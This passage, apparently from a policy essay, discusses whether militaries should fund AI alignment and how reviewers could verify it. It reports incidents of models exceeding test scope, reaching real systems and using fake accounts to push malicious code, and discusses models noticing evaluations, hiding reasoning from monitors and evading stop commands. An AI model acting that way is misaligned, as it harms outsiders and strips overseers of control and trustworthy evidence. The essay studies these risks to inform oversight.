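Civilian buyers have not insisted on alignment either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not rejected them.

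The usual reply is that containment becomes harder to guarantee as agents become more capable, and several incidents in 2026 support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them real internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

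In a separate evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

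Neither set of incidents shows an agent breaking through a properly configured barrier. In the first, people had set up the barrier wrongly, and in the second, AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In both, the models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. But military staff misconfigure networks too, and once a barrier is open, the safety of outsiders depends on how the agent behaves.

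Suppose a military network is accidentally left open in one mission in 500, and an agent that can reach outsiders harms them one time in five, close to the rate in the AISI test. Outsiders are then harmed in one mission in 2,500. To cut this to one in 25,000, the ministry can make configuration errors ten times rarer or make the agent ten times less likely to harm outsiders it can reach. If a checklist and a second inspection can make the errors that rare, the ministry has little reason to pay for alignment. It has more reason when the remaining gaps are ones the agent finds for itself, because inspectors cannot close a gap they do not know about. The two probabilities are then no longer independent, since an agent that looks for gaps is probably more likely to misuse them.

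The reply therefore applies mainly to capable agents that work on networks. Even in those cases, a ministry that can do without the extra capability could buy a weaker agent, which is easier to contain.

### How well anyone can show that a model is aligned

A reviewer who asked for alignment would need a way to check it. The closest model for such a check is the kind of report AI companies now write about their own systems.

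In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

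METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They assessed the company's reasoning but did not run new tests on the models.

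A weapons reviewer should be wary of approving an agent on the grounds that its limited capability makes it safe. The agent may stop being safe when the supplier delivers the next version, because the army is usually paying for greater capability.

XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking evaluation. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised that they were being evaluated. If two expert organisations cannot agree on the reason, an army lawyer is unlikely to find it by ordering more trials of the same sort.

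One way around the problem is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably captured real information about the activity. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Their tool could also help an AI auditor investigate a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data, which most military buyers also lack. Buyers would still need access to the model's internal activity, so a ministry would have to ask for that in the contract.

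Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they think. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

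For now, a reviewer could treat this kind of monitor as an additional safeguard but not as a replacement for a boundary. This gives a ministry less to buy but makes the research easier to justify to a military sponsor, because the goal is now a working monitor rather than a full theory of neural networks. Funding research into when monitors fail would help civilian developers as much as armies.

### Law-following AI and the unlawful order

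In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that developers also build AI agents that refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people they serve. Human agents, such as employees, already have to obey the law whatever their employer tells them. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents the same duty without giving them legal rights.

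They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their masters regardless of the law, and worry that the market could favour them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that they do not think lawsuits would be enough, partly because officials often have legal immunity. They would therefore require certification before a government used an agent in a high-risk role. Hernandez Delgado suggests that substantial retraining could trigger another check. Certification would resemble a weapons review, but would cover how the agent responds to orders as well as what it can do.

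Suppose a navy's AI agent controls an armed drone, and an officer orders it to fire on unarmed sailors swimming away from a sunken ship. Customary law would require a human sailor to refuse, because the order is clearly unlawful. A law-following agent would also refuse, but an obedient one would fire. Alignment usually means doing what developers and users intend, which gives no clear answer here because the officer intends the attack and the developer presumably does not.

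Refusing makes the agent less controllable in one respect, but not necessarily harder to stop. A developer could train it to decline some attacks and still obey every order to cease fire. This is fairly safe because the law forbids many attacks but seldom forbids holding fire. People can still die, for example if an air-defence agent wrongly decides that shooting down a missile would be illegal.

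An army would also want the agent to do no more than refuse. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include models that assisted fraud and models that coached whistleblowers. The navy can accept an agent that refuses to help kill the swimmers, but it will not buy one that also organises dissent among the crew.

Many orders are harder to judge. If the target is an enemy officer in a house with six civilians, experienced lawyers might disagree about whether the attack is proportionate. An agent that refused would be replacing the commander's judgement with its own. It would be more practical for the agent to refuse clearly unlawful orders and send doubtful ones to a lawyer, along with a record of its concerns. Both sides could still manipulate the agent. The officer at sea could tell it that the swimmers are armed divers, and an enemy could plant false reports of civilians around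 a command post.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that much of the law depends on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI. Hernandez Delgado adds that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. To follow its spirit, an agent has to understand the law's purpose, which may be as hard to teach as human values. The agent might also comply only while someone is testing it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods cannot reliably produce law-following agents.

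The law of war has a practical advantage as a subject for this research, because ministries have already written long manuals on it. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that teaching a model to understand the document that sets out its intended behaviour helped later alignment training carry over to new situations. A military developer could try the same method with a law-of-war manual, test the model on invented cases, and publish the results.

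An ordinary weapons review gives the developer no reason to build an agent that refuses unlawful orders. An agent can pass even if an officer could order it to kill shipwrecked sailors, just as a rifle can pass even though someone could misuse it. Governments would need a separate rule to create demand for agents that refuse such orders. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use", which caused its dispute with Anthropic, does not rule out such a rule, because firing on the sailors would be unlawful. But the military would almost certainly want its own lawyers to define what the agent may refuse.

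### Objections to military funding of alignment research

Secrecy could keep the results of weapons reviews from people trying to align AI agents. An army that discovers why its agents evade a stop command may classify the finding, because an enemy could use it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot examine. A classified review would be such a judgement. Companies also withhold evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A military sponsor could reduce the harm from secrecy by publishing test methods and classifying only the results for particular weapons. DARPA's work on secure helicopters used software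 that anyone can now download, which shows that military research does not have to stay secret.

Some researchers object to helping armies at all. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left an American university for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. For alignment work, the worry is that more reliable agents would let generals deploy autonomous weapons sooner and in more places. By contrast, in *Building Trust through Testing* (2020), Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz urged the Pentagon to invest in better ways of testing machine-learning systems.

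Those who favour the funding can reply that the Pentagon is already seeking tens of billions of dollars for drones, and will field them with or without alignment research. This is a good argument for paying more testers to examine weapons that the military has already decided to buy. It is a weaker argument for funding alignment researchers, who are scarce, because a military contract may take them away from civilian work. The argument fails where unreliability is the only thing stopping the military from fielding a weapon.

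Obedient agents could also concentrate power. A leader who wants to seize control of a country, or fire on protesters, has always needed soldiers willing to do it, and some have refused. Agents that obey every order would remove that check. O'Keefe and colleagues' phrase "AI henchmen" refers to this danger, and *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Fazl Barez and colleagues, 2025) examines how to resist it. Research that makes agents more controllable increases the danger unless someone also decides who may control them. Law-following agents would help against an illegal coup, but less against a government that can rewrite the law first. Requiring two officials from different institutions to approve certain orders, and keeping the logs where neither can delete them, would protect against some abuses without relying on the agent's judgement.

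A low standard could leave people worse off than no standard. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. If a ministry adopted one of those tests as its threshold, suppliers would train for it, and commanders might trust an agent that had learned only to pass the test. They might then remove the boundaries that had been protecting civilians. A reviewer can limit this risk by certifying only what the evidence supports, such as use on three specific servers. An inspector can check that limit, and the approval gives no one grounds to connect the agent to other servers.
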